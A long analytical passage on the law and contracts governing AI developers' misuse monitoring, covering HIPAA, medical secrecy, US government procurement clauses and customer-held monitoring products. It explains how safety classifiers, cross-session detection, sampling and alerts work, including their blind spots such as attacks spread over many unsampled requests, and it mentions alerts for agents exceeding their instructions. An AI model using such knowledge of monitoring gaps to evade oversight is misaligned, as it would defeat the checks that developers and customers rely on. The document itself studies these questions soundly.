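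When the agreement ends, the supplier must return or destroy the information if feasible. HHS's *Cloud Computing* gives an example where destruction would be infeasible because another law requires the supplier to keep the data. A developer that only wants to keep its abuse log has a weaker case for calling destruction infeasible, but HHS's sample agreement includes an alternative clause that lets the supplier keep what it needs for its own management and administration until the need ends. Anthropic's two-year storage of flagged conversations could fit that clause if misuse monitoring counts as management and administration.

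### Is misuse monitoring "management and administration"?

The regulation does not define the phrase, and no HHS guidance or court ruling appears to apply it to AI misuse monitoring.

Developers can argue that every supplier has to keep its service secure, enforce its terms and remove customers who break the law, and that this is what administration ordinarily means. Pursuing its own purpose doesn't disqualify a developer from this exception, which exists to allow that. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the same purpose would make the developer a controller.

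HIPAA's security rules also support monitoring by developers, because they apply directly to business associates. A business associate must guard patient information against reasonably anticipated threats, have procedures to detect security violations, and regularly review records such as audit logs. A thief with a hospital's stolen key is such a threat, so the developer arguably has a legal duty to look for one. The developer's agreement with the hospital must require it to tell the hospital if it finds one.

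The argument against developers starts with the words "if necessary". Anthropic's agreement covers patient data in some services that store no prompts, so it can evidently run at least part of its business without a 30-day log. Anthropic can reply that a more capable model needs closer monitoring, but its temporary exemption for Fable weakens that reply.

A vendor's use of patient data for its own management and administration must also be "proper". Fisher Phillips' *How Healthcare Organizations Must Vet AI Vendors That Overstate Their Compliance* advises that training a vendor's own commercial model on patient information is generally neither proper management and administration nor data aggregation. Training benefits the vendor's business at least as much as monitoring does, so a benefit to the business can't be enough to make a use proper. A more plausible test is whether the vendor is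 keeping its existing service safe or getting something new from the data. Misuse monitoring passes that test, at least until the developer uses flagged patient notes to train a better classifier.

As under the GDPR, monitoring that protects strangers is the hardest case. Still, a company that sells a potentially dangerous capability has good reason to check that nobody is using it to kill people, and such checks seem closer to running the service responsibly than to exploiting patients' data. Real-time scanning and limited review of flagged content probably fit the exception. Storing every prompt is less likely to fit, because records kept by the customer may serve the same purpose.

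HIPAA's data aggregation exception could allow a developer to make some comparisons between customers. If an attacker has stolen keys from five hospitals, the developer could compare the hospitals' traffic to find the attacker, since keeping intruders out is part of running each hospital. The exception does not obviously cover matching a hospital's prompts with a bank's. For that, the developer could use de-identified information, which HIPAA does not restrict, if its agreement with the hospital allows it to de-identify the data. A count of blocked requests is easy to de-identify, but a doctor's free-text notes are hard.

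### What express wording can and cannot do

Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment Compliance Through Contracting BAAs and Data Governance* (2026) advises hospitals to make sure the agreement explicitly permits the data flows and access an AI system will involve. Vendors' wording can be much more general. The agreement Anthropic (2024) offered in January of that year, since replaced, let the company use patient information for its proper management and administration. The clauses on using and disclosing that information did not mention misuse monitoring. They also let Anthropic rely on the customer's instructions to determine the minimum necessary, so a hospital that wanted narrower limits had a reason to put them in writing.

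Naming misuse monitoring in the agreement records what both sides understood and lets the hospital limit who reads what. But even with clear wording, the agreement can authorise a use only if the hospital could do it itself or one of the two exceptions covers it.

The most useful wording would therefore describe part of the monitoring as a service to the hospital. A hospital may audit how its staff use software, so it may hire the developer to do that. The regulation lists "fraud and abuse detection" among a hospital's permitted operations, although in health law the phrase usually means false billing and similar conduct, not misuse of an AI model.

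Fisher Phillips also warns that a vendor's standard terms may grant broad rights over customer data that contradict its business associate agreement, and that the permissive terms often prevail in practice. Anthropic's 2024 business associate agreement, however, stated that it would override conflicting terms.

### Encryption does not take a supplier outside HIPAA

HHS considers a cloud company a business associate even if it stores only encrypted patient information and has no key to it. The department calls this a "no-view" service. It reasons that encryption stops unauthorised people from reading records but does not stop malware from corrupting them or ensure that doctors can reach them in an emergency.

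Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't exempt a developer from HIPAA either. HHS exempts only a "conduit", such as the postal service, which carries information and holds it only as long as delivery requires. An AI model processes a patient's notes and creates new text about the patient, so its developer needs an agreement with the hospital even if it keeps no data. HHS has enforced the requirement for an agreement against at least one hospital system, Oregon Health & Science University, which had stored information about more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without one.

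Some suppliers offer customer-managed encryption keys, which the customer controls and can withdraw. Misuse monitoring with these keys is still not a no-view service, because the software has to decrypt a prompt to analyse it and can do so while the key is active. If the hospital withdraws the key, the stored copy becomes unreadable, but the software may already have read it.

If a thief copies a log that meets HHS's encryption standard, the supplier does not have to report a breach unless the thief also gets the encryption key, in which case it generally does. If a hospital sends notes on 700 different patients a day, a 30-day log could concern up to 21,000 people, and whether the hospital has to notify all of them or none could depend on where the key was.

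A hospital that controls the encryption keys is responsible for some failures itself. HHS does not hold the supplier responsible for those that are solely the hospital's, such as letting a former employee keep access to a key.

Under HHS guidance, a supplier that blocks a hospital's access to patient information is using that information improperly. A developer that suspects misuse can presumably stop answering prompts, but it should still let the hospital retrieve any saved files or conversations about patients.

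HHS also recognises that a supplier may hold patient information without knowing it, for instance because a doctor has pasted a chart into an ordinary account. The supplier has a defence if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known about it. That period can start when a human reviewer opens a flagged conversation and finds a patient's chart, because the developer then knows that it holds patient information.

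### What Anthropic and OpenAI cover

Anthropic accepts patient data for its most capable models, with 30-day storage. *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* lists the combinations that Anthropic's agreement covers. In the table, "HIPAA configuration" means settings that the hospital has to switch on.

| How the hospital uses Claude | Storage | Agreement covers patient data? | Covered Models, such as Fable? |
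|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA-ready API | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary API | None (ZDR) | Yes | Only if Anthropic authorises it |
| Ordinary API | 30 days | No | Yes |
| Chat on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, with the HIPAA configuration | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan | None (ZDR) | Yes | Only if Anthropic authorises it |
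| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, without the HIPAA configuration | 30 days | No | Yes |

In two of these rows, Fable will answer a question about a patient even though the agreement doesn't cover that use. Many individual features are also available without being covered. According to Anthropic, hospital staff can use Claude Code extensions for popular code editors and can link Claude to outside services, but the agreement covers neither. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a feature is approved for patient data just because its staff can open it.

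Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about whether the agreement covers Claude on Microsoft's cloud. According to one page, the agreement doesn't apply to services bought through another cloud provider, but the other lists Claude in Microsoft Foundry as covered. A hospital using Foundry should get a written answer on whether it is covered before sending patient notes.

OpenAI is more permissive than Anthropic about stored data. Its *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* requires a signed agreement and an account set up with what OpenAI calls Modified Retention. A hospital that meets both conditions can use the listed parts of the API for patient information "even if data is retained". The list includes uploaded files and batch jobs, which Anthropic blocks on its HIPAA-ready API.

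OpenAI applies the same rule under Safety Retention, so its employees could still read flagged patient notes after a hospital signs OpenAI's health agreement. OpenAI is less permissive about web search. The agreement does not cover live search through the API, and it covers search of stored pages only in a project with zero data retention (ZDR).

### Why hospitals still ask for ZDR

HIPAA does not limit how long a supplier may keep patient information while its contract is running. It requires an agreement, safeguards and a limit on unnecessary use, and the supplier must return or destroy the information when the contract ends. A hospital that rejects Fable because of the 30-day log is usually following its own policy, and its managers should not tell doctors that HIPAA required the decision.

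Anthropic's rules may add to the confusion. Its business associate agreement covers patient data on the ordinary API only if zero data retention is switched on, so a hospital's programmers could easily conclude that the law requires zero data retention.

The policy can still be a good one. HIPAA requires each hospital to assess the risks to its patients' information, and a hospital may reasonably decide that another copy, kept for a month, isn't worth the risk that a thief steals it or a court demands it. State laws can also be stricter than HIPAA, which generally leaves stricter laws in force.

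### Where medical secrecy is stricter

A separate US federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, protects records from federally assisted programmes that treat substance use disorders. Congress wanted people to seek treatment without fearing that their records would be used to prosecute them. Even confirming that someone attends such a programme can breach the regulation, so a single line in a prompt may breach it.

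A programme can share records without the patient's consent if the recipient is a "qualified service organization", a supplier that agrees in writing to follow Part 2 and to resist improper attempts to obtain the records in court. This exception covers only information the supplier needs to serve the programme. It does not generally allow the supplier to use records for its own management and administration, so a developer would find it hard to justify searching for weapons makers under it.

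A 2024 reform lets patients give a single consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. A hospital or business associate that receives records under that consent may generally use them as HIPAA allows, so the argument about management and administration applies again. Even then, nobody may use the records in proceedings against the patient without specific consent or a special court order. A developer that hands over its whole log in response to an ordinary subpoena could breach this rule without knowing that the log contains such records.

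**Germany.** Under section 203 of the criminal code, a doctor who reveals a patient's secret without authority faces up to a year in prison or a fine. The section also covers lawyers and several other professions. Since 2017 it has let these professionals share secrets with outside suppliers as far as necessary to use the suppliers' services. The doctor must make sure the supplier is bound to secrecy, and the supplier's staff can also be prosecuted for revealing what they learn.

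Whether human review is "necessary" to use the model is debatable. A developer can say that it sells the model only with review, so every user has to accept review. A prosecutor could reply that the doctor could have chosen a comparable model without review, an argument that gets stronger as more developers offer one. A doctor who risks prison also has more reason to avoid testing that argument in court than a company that risks a contract dispute.

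In England, doctors owe patients a common law duty of confidence, which is separate from data protection law. NHS guidance accepts implied consent when staff share information for a patient's direct care. For most other purposes, the hospital needs explicit consent, a legal requirement or approval, or a public interest strong enough to override the duty.

The Royal Free NHS hospital trust in London gave the Google-owned AI company DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records to test an app that detects kidney injury. In 2017 the National Data Guardian, Fiona Caldicott, advised that implied consent did not cover the transfer, because testing an app was not direct care. The UK's data protection regulator also found that the trust had broken the law.

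If testing a medical app isn't direct care, enforcing an AI developer's usage policy surely isn't either. A hospital could argue that scanning for stolen accounts is part of keeping a clinical tool secure, but that argument would not cover a reviewer who reads a patient's notes to look for signs of weapons development. The usual approval for using NHS records without consent, under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, is limited to medical purposes, so it doesn't cover enforcing a usage policy.

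Developers have more freedom with anonymous information. In *Source Informatics* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that pharmacists did not breach confidence by selling anonymised prescription data to a company. A court would probably treat a bare classifier score the same way if it could not be linked to a patient.

### A toxicologist asks about a nerve agent

Suppose a man arrives at a US hospital with pinpoint pupils and seizures after opening a container at a disused depot. The hospital's toxicologist pastes the case notes into Claude Fable through the HIPAA-ready API and asks which agents fit the symptoms, how long the substance stays dangerous on clothing, and how soon the antidotes will stop working. A classifier labels the conversation as possible chemical weapons work.

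The doctors and nurses treating the man may read all his notes. The hospital's security staff may investigate the alert as part of running the hospital, but they should need only the toxicologist's name, the time and the questions. A phone call to the emergency department would resolve the alert faster than reading the chart.

Anthropic's software may process the notes, because the agreement covers the service. An Anthropic reviewer may read them only if the agreement includes the management and administration exception, or something equivalent, and only as far as necessary. The reviewer needs to know whether someone is using the account to make a weapon, and can usually tell from the customer's identity and the toxicologist's questions, with the patient's details removed. If the next question were about producing the agent, the reviewer would have a better reason to read further, but the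 patient's age, medical history and next of kin would still be irrelevant.

The reviewer is probably allowed to read the questions but probably not the full notes. If Anthropic wants an outside chemical weapons expert to review the material, it needs a written agreement with that expert, or at least assurances of confidentiality. Whether anyone may tell the police is a separate question.

Fewer people would read the notes if the facts were different. If the notes included records from a methadone clinic, Part 2 could bar the Anthropic reviewer from reading them unless the patient had consented. A German toxicologist would risk prosecution if a court later decided that the review was unnecessary, and an English toxicologist could not rely on the patient's implied consent to the review. If the hospital used OpenAI under Private Retention, OpenAI's staff would not normally read the conversation.

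Such false alarms would be routine for a busy poisons service. If the service sent 200 questions a day and the classifier flagged 5% of them, that would be ten flagged conversations a day. If Anthropic treated them all as violations and kept each for two years, it would hold 7,300 conversations about poisoned patients, and quite possibly none would involve a real weapons maker.

The hospital can reduce the problem by telling Anthropic in advance which account belongs to its toxicologists. The toxicologists can also ask about "a man in his forties" without pasting in the chart. But nerve agent cases are so rare that the date and the hospital's name could still identify the patient.

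## How do public bodies buy AI that its developer wants to monitor?

Banks and hospitals mostly accept a developer's contract or negotiate changes to it, but a national government can write its own and offer every supplier the same terms. It also holds records that few private customers have, from military intelligence to tax returns, and criminal law protects many of them.

Governments also object to a private company judging how they use what they buy. If Anthropic blocks an intelligence analyst, it may be overruling a decision that the law leaves to the government, whereas closing a fraudster's account stops someone who is breaking the law.

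A town council has much less bargaining power. It usually buys on the same standard terms as a small clinic, unless it can use a contract that a central purchasing agency has negotiated.

### What federal policy requires

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for US agencies and has issued two memoranda on buying AI. The first, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025), tells agencies to permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. Like developers' own promises about training, the ban doesn't cover storage or human review, so agencies have to address those in each contract.

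The second memorandum, OMB's M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), is mainly about political neutrality. It requires new contracts for large language models to include terms on what the administration calls unbiased AI. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies must also ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy and may ask about its enterprise-level controls. An agency can therefore find out which uses the vendor forbids before it signs. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) adds that agencies should not demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

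In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) put the memorandum into its purchasing policy. The policy covers the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Staff there have good reasons to ask questions that a safety classifier would flag.

US agencies generally may not put federal data in a cloud service until the service is authorised under FedRAMP, the government's security assessment programme. Assessors check how the vendor controls access, screens its staff, logs what they do and responds to security breaches. FedRAMP doesn't ban misuse monitoring or limit which uses a vendor may forbid. A vendor could pass the assessment while storing every prompt for 30 days and reading the flagged ones.

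But each authorisation covers a defined set of systems, known as the boundary. If a monitoring tool copies prompts to a log outside the boundary, federal data end up in a system the assessors never examined. The vendor must either bring the log and the tools its reviewers use inside the boundary, or keep government content out of them.

### The clause that comes closest to regulating monitoring

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which other federal agencies buy. It published drafts of a standard AI clause in March and June 2026 and issued the final version at the end of September.

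The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let vendors use government data only to perform the contract, to support and maintain the system, or for other purposes the contracting officer approved in writing. Vendors could not keep the data longer than the contract expressly allowed, and at the end they had to delete all copies, including backups and anything derived from the data. But after a security incident, they had to preserve the relevant logs for at least 90 days.

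Two of its terms would have restricted cross-session detection. The first would have required vendors to keep government data separate from other customers' data, which would make it hard to compare an agency's prompts with a bank's. The second would have barred vendors from using government data to improve any machine learning model. Read literally, that term would stop a developer from using an agency's flagged prompts to train a better safety classifier.

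Under the draft's "eyes off" limits on human access, staff could read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or "respond to incidents", and the government had to be able to see a log of each access. The paragraph did not define an incident, but elsewhere the draft used the definition in US information security law, which includes violations of acceptable use policies. A developer could have argued that a breach of its own usage policy was an incident, so its staff could read the conversation. An agency would have replied that the definition covers only the agency's own policies.

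In June GSA replaced that exception with technical controls. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists controls that stop staff from viewing government data, encryption that makes the data unreadable to them, and audit logs that don't capture its content. Software could still scan prompts. The controls applied during "normal operations", and the draft didn't explain whether those include a suspected attack.

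The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) asked GSA to state whether the clause prohibited human review for safety or "abuse moderation". Most of the association's members build on or use other companies' models, and it warned that they cannot prevent the developers from reading content. Under such a ban, a reseller would have been making a promise to the government about what another company's employees would do. The association wanted protection from liability when a developer refused to change its standard terms.

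### Could a vendor still refuse?

Both drafts also barred models from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though neither required the vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer can train a model to decline dangerous requests, or it can run a separate classifier that blocks them. The drafts would have left the trained refusals in place, but a developer might have had to switch off the classifier for government users. The government would then have lost the safeguard that developers can adjust much more easily when they discover a new kind of attack.

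The March draft also gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". The June draft limited the licence to the work described in the contract, but kept the ban on refusals.

### What GSA finally issued

GSA issued the final clause as a deviation from its own regulations, which let it skip formal rulemaking for now. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and that it took effect on 19 October. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule, which will involve another round of public comment.

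The final clause lets companies that provide hosting, technical support, security and similar services see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. As under the GDPR and HIPAA, a developer can more easily justify searching for stolen keys under that wording than enforcing its own usage policy.

The vendor must tell the agency within seven days about any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. A developer that turned off a misuse classifier to satisfy one government customer might therefore have to report it. The clause also overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA rewrote much of the clause after June, so an agency should check that the final text still restricts human access and refusals before relying on those restrictions.

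The most useful addition for misuse monitoring is a definition of "government usage context". It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or in combination, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) traces the idea to a test proposed by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University.

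GSA's drafts excluded technical data, such as processing times and token counts (a measure of how much text a model handles), from the definition of government data unless it revealed usage context. Suppose a classifier normally blocks 40 questions a day about industrial control systems from one agency, and the number rises to 400 a day for a week. A commercial customer might regard that count as harmless metadata, but it could reveal that an agency is preparing a cyber operation. The signals that are usually least intrusive for developers to collect may therefore need the same protection as the prompts.

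The clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data. As Nvidia's Bruce Andrews put it in comments that Will quotes, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." A developer that runs its own abuse log would be handling that data. A developer that saw none of the records, because the cloud provider or the agency held them all, would have a good argument that the clause did not bind it, so GSA has given developers a reason to leave the records with someone else.

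### Staff screening for police and tax records

Two kinds of records come with their own rules about who may read them.

The FBI's security policy for criminal justice information protects data from its national systems, such as fingerprints and criminal histories, when police forces and their suppliers use it. A supplier's employees must pass a fingerprint-based background check before they can access this information unencrypted, and the supplier must sign the FBI's security addendum. Metadata that a cloud provider derives from the unencrypted information needs the same protection, so a classifier's note about a suspect's record would probably need it too.

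The rules for federal tax information are stricter about purpose. Section 6103 of the US tax code lets tax authorities share returns with contractors for tax administration, which does not include searching for people who are designing weapons. An employee of such a contractor who looks at a return without authority commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, even if the employee tells nobody. State agencies that receive federal tax data must also follow the Internal Revenue Service's Publication 1075, which requires background checks on contractors' staff, requires agencies to notify the service before a contractor gets access, and bars access from outside the United States.

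A developer with reviewers in London and San Francisco could not put flagged tax conversations in its ordinary review queue. It would need a separate group of screened reviewers in the United States, and even they would need a reason connected to tax administration before opening a return. A state tax office would find it simpler to have its own staff review the alerts.

### Isolated deployments

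Some agencies run models on systems to which the developer has little or no access. In 2024, Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet. The following year, Anthropic released Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and said they refuse less often when handling classified information.

The table shows what monitoring usually remains possible as the deployment becomes more isolated.

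| Where the model runs | Real-time scanning | Comparison with other customers | Developer's staff reading flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its terms allow |
| Separate government cloud | Yes | Only if the contract lets signals leave | Screened staff, if the contract allows |
| Classified network without internet | Yes, with software installed there | Only with what the agency releases | Only staff with security clearance and a need to see it |

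On a classified network, the developer can install its classifiers beside the model and have them send alerts to the agency's security staff. The classifiers go out of date unless the agency brings in updates. For example, a classifier installed in June won't detect a new attack the developer discovers in July until someone brings the new version onto the network.

The developer also learns little from the alerts, because the agency probably won't release the prompts. It might release a monthly count of alerts after checking that the count reveals nothing classified.

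Isolation also removes some of the danger. A criminal who steals an API key cannot use it from the internet, and agencies already watch their classified networks for dishonest insiders. The remaining gap is official misuse, because the people who receive the alerts work for the senior officials who might approve something the developer forbids.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department in early 2026 concerned that gap. Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human control, but the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

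The department argued that the law and its own policies already limit what the military may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. Anthropic replied that current models are too unreliable to control weapons on their own. It also argued that surveillance law does not yet account for AI's ability to combine scattered data into a picture of a person's life.

Talks failed at the end of February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep it out of defence work. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary, and the courts may have ruled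 again since.

Anthropic could set limits by refusing to sign, but the department could find another supplier and punish the refusal. They disagreed about what the contract should permit, not about anything a classifier had flagged. Even if a developer wins such a restriction, on a classified network it depends on the customer to learn about violations.

OpenAI tried to deal with this in the agreement it announced with the department as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. It said it would supply its models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve OpenAI employees with security clearance. By OpenAI's account, a developer can keep some technical oversight of classified work, though outsiders cannot check how well that oversight works.

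Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) says GSA's March draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft's licence to use AI for any lawful purpose closely resembled what the defence department had wanted. But Letson and colleagues date GSA's first version to January, so the breakup cannot fully explain the clause.

### How the EU institutions handled Microsoft

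The EU's own institutions must follow a data protection law much like the GDPR, and a separate authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor, enforces it. In March 2024 the Supervisor found that the European Commission had broken this law in its use of Microsoft 365. The Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft collected and for what purposes. The Commission had also failed to ensure proper protection for data that left the European Economic Area.

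The European Data Protection Supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after the European Commission and Microsoft changed the contract. Microsoft agreed to process the data only for specified purposes and on the Commission's instructions. The new terms also limited who outside the European Economic Area could receive personal data, and for what reasons.

The case concerned office software, but the same test would apply to an AI contract. If the vendor may use data for "security and integrity", the contract would probably need to specify whether that includes looking for customers who break the vendor's rules, and which data the vendor needs to do so.

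The two systems also treat location differently. GSA's March draft required vendors to keep government data within agreed premises or authorised services, and to get the agency's written consent before anyone accessed it from elsewhere. European law allows transfers under certain conditions, and generally treats remote access from another country as a transfer. If an EU institution's prompts sit on a server in Dublin and the developer's reviewer opens them in San Francisco, the data have legally left Europe, which the institution would miss if it asked only where the server is.

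### When the agency has to keep the conversation

Privacy terms usually call for data to be deleted early, but public records law can forbid an agency from deleting it. Under the US Federal Records Act, an agency may destroy its records only as the National Archives has authorised. Not every conversation with a model is a record worth keeping, but the prompts and answers may document a government decision if an official uses the model to work out why the agency should refuse a permit.

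Zero data retention (ZDR) would then leave the agency without a record unless it saved its own copy. A 30-day log doesn't solve this either, because the developer deletes it on a schedule designed for detecting misuse. The simplest solution is for the agency to save the conversation in its own records system before the vendor deletes it. GSA's March draft supported this by requiring tools to export conversations, and it let the government tell the vendor in writing not to delete data when the contract ended.

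Once the agency has a copy, people can ask to see it. In 2025 *New Scientist* used the UK's Freedom of Information Act to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary.

Monitoring records raise the same issue. The March draft counted logs and "derivative data" produced by the AI system as government data, which the government would own. A classifier's note that an official appeared to be writing malware could therefore belong to the agency. If a journalist requested the note, an agency with custody of it would have to respond and decide whether an exemption for personnel or investigative records applied.

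### A police force analyses seized malware

Suppose a US city's police force seizes a laptop from a man suspected of extorting dental clinics. A forensic examiner finds ransomware on it, software that encrypts victims' files and demands payment to unlock them. The force buys Claude Fable directly from Anthropic, with the ordinary 30-day log. Over three days, the examiner sends Claude 60 requests asking how the program spreads, how it hides and whether a mistake in its code would let the clinics recover their files.

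Nearly all of the examiner's requests look like malware development, and the first few might go unanswered. Anthropic's cross-session detection then finds that another account asked Claude to fix bugs in the same program two weeks earlier. That match could be the best lead in the case, but it also makes the false alarm more convincing, because the examiner now looks like a member of the gang. If Anthropic closes both accounts, the examiner loses the tool and the gang learns that someone has noticed the program.

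Whether an Anthropic reviewer is allowed to read the conversation depends on what the examiner pasted into it. The ransomware came from a suspect's laptop, so the FBI's policy probably doesn't cover it, although state law or a court order may restrict the investigation file. If the examiner added the suspect's criminal history from an FBI database, only a reviewer who had passed the fingerprint check could open the conversation. The examiner should leave the criminal history out because it is irrelevant to how the code works.

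The force also needs its own copy of all 60 requests and their answers. If prosecutors rely on the analysis, the defence may want to know what the examiner asked and whether the model made mistakes. A trial could take place a year after Anthropic's ordinary log expires.

The force could have registered the account with Anthropic in advance, like the hospital with its toxicologists. It could also have named someone outside the forensic unit to handle alerts. Anthropic could then have sent that person the time and type of the alert without the content.

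A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, would help that person check the alert. Anthropic could send the hash of the uploaded program, and the force could compare it with the hashes in its evidence register. A match would show that the program came from the case, and nobody at Anthropic would have to read it. Without a match, someone at the force would need to ask the examiner where the program came from. The method works only for complete, unaltered files, so it wouldn't help if the examiner had pasted a few hundred lines of code into the prompt.

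## Can detection run on records that the customer holds?

Detection can run on records that the customer holds, but the vendor's software still has to read them. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered customer-held monitoring, in which the records used for detection sit in storage the customer controls and the developer's or cloud provider's software analyses them. This largely removes the vendor's own log of the customer's content and can remove human review by the vendor. But the customer has a new store of confidential text to protect, and an attacker who moves between customers is harder to catch.

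### A credit memo under Anthropic's system

Suppose the bank has set up Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and the lending officer asks Claude Fable for another credit memo. The request reaches the model as before, and only the location of the stored copy changes. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, what the company calls Sealed Safety Data goes to the customer's own storage. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the transfer is complete.

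Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of the bank's traffic, adding the newest requests each day and dropping the oldest. Anthropic says the systems look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a credential. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case". The bank's security team collects the case from the bank's storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software it already uses to track security alerts.

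Anthropic still applies its 30-day requirement wherever it offers Covered Models, so the bank probably has to keep the records for 30 days even if the software analyses a shorter period.

EFS has three options that customers switch on separately: storage in their own cloud account, encryption under their own keys, and fully automated review. A bank that chose only storage would hold the records, but Anthropic staff might still be able to review them.

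Who runs the analysis depends on where the bank buys Claude. Anthropic runs it for customers of its own API and of Claude Platform on AWS. AWS operates the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock, and Google operates them on the version of Claude that it manages. In both cases, the content stays in that company's environment. Microsoft Foundry customers were still waiting for EFS in late November.

On Bedrock, AWS hosts the storage, runs the analysis and probably holds the bank's keys in its key service, so the bank relies on AWS to keep those functions apart. When a bank buys directly from Anthropic, one company stores the records and another analyses them.

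### How OpenAI chooses what to store

OpenAI began a phased rollout of Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 22 September 2026. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by a consultancy that advises companies on AI, summarises OpenAI's implementation guide. Together with OpenAI's own announcement, it gives this sequence:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction to the system, or a sampling policy selects one.
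2. The system encrypts the prompt and response.
3. It writes the encrypted record to the customer's own storage on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure, with a 30-day expiry. The customer must not set its storage to delete the record earlier.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where the record sits, but no copy of the record.
5. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the full alert.

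PSP therefore stores only some of the traffic, while EFS appears to store all of it. In the earlier example of a bank's 30-day log, EFS would hold all 300,000 requests. If OpenAI's classifiers referred 5% of requests and its sampling policy picked another 1% (both figures are invented), PSP would hold about 18,000. An intruder who broke into the bank's storage would find far less under PSP than under EFS.

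The smaller store also gives the software less to compare. Suppose an attacker spreads a campaign over 60 ordinary-looking requests, and a classifier refers none of them. With a 1% sample, there is a 55% chance that the system stores none of the requests and a 12% chance that it stores at least two, the minimum needed for a comparison. Bulk abuse such as the dating apps would still leave plenty of samples. OpenAI could sample an account more heavily once something looked wrong, but it couldn't recover earlier requests that nobody had stored.

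*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade report on the preview, cites Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, who described the companies' disagreement at the time as one about evidence. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. About a week later, Anthropic announced EFS, which brought it much closer to OpenAI's position.

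OpenAI also runs PSP on records that it stores itself, under the name Private Retention. The table shows both versions.

| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records sit | Customer's Amazon or Google storage | Customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | OpenAI's servers |
| Which traffic goes in | Prompts and outputs | Referred or sampled interactions | Flagged content and a sample |
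| Who controls the keys | Customer, if it chooses that option | Customer, if it chooses that option | Customer, according to the August preview |
| Who runs the analysis | Anthropic, or AWS or Google on their platforms | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who gets the full alert | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| What the vendor's staff learn | No content with automated review on; unclear whether they see the alert | Category and severity | Category and severity |
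| Main exceptions | Legal duties; possibly flagged content | Suspected child abuse images | Suspected child abuse images; any review the law requires |
| Cost | No fee to Anthropic; the cloud provider charges for storage and transfers | Customer pays for its storage; OpenAI gave no price in its preview | OpenAI gave no price in its preview |
| Availability | Public beta for eligible customers | Phased rollout since September | Customers for whom OpenAI withdraws ZDR on a model |

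Neither system is open to every business. Anthropic warns on its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* application page that completing the form does not guarantee access. OpenAI requires prior approval for ZDR and sets further technical and operational requirements for customers who add PSP. A small clinic without staff to run its own cloud storage may find these requirements harder to meet than the privacy terms.

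### What the customer receives when something looks wrong

A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. This keeps a patient's notes out of the alert system, which many of the hospital's security staff may be able to read. It also means whoever receives the alert has to find the conversation elsewhere.

An alert can contain very little information. For example, OpenAI's agent alerts, which may be separate from PSP, warn customers that an agent may be exceeding its instructions. According to OpenAI's documentation, the customer's server first receives a message with only an alert ID. The customer's software then fetches the details using that ID and an API key with the right permission.

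According to OpenAI, the returned fields include the time, the model, identifiers for the request and the response, and one of four categories: possible unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity, or "other". Another field can hold a short description of the reason, but it is empty for zero data retention (ZDR) requests. A separate field shows whether OpenAI registered a block on the request, though OpenAI warns that a registered block does not confirm that the agent stopped.

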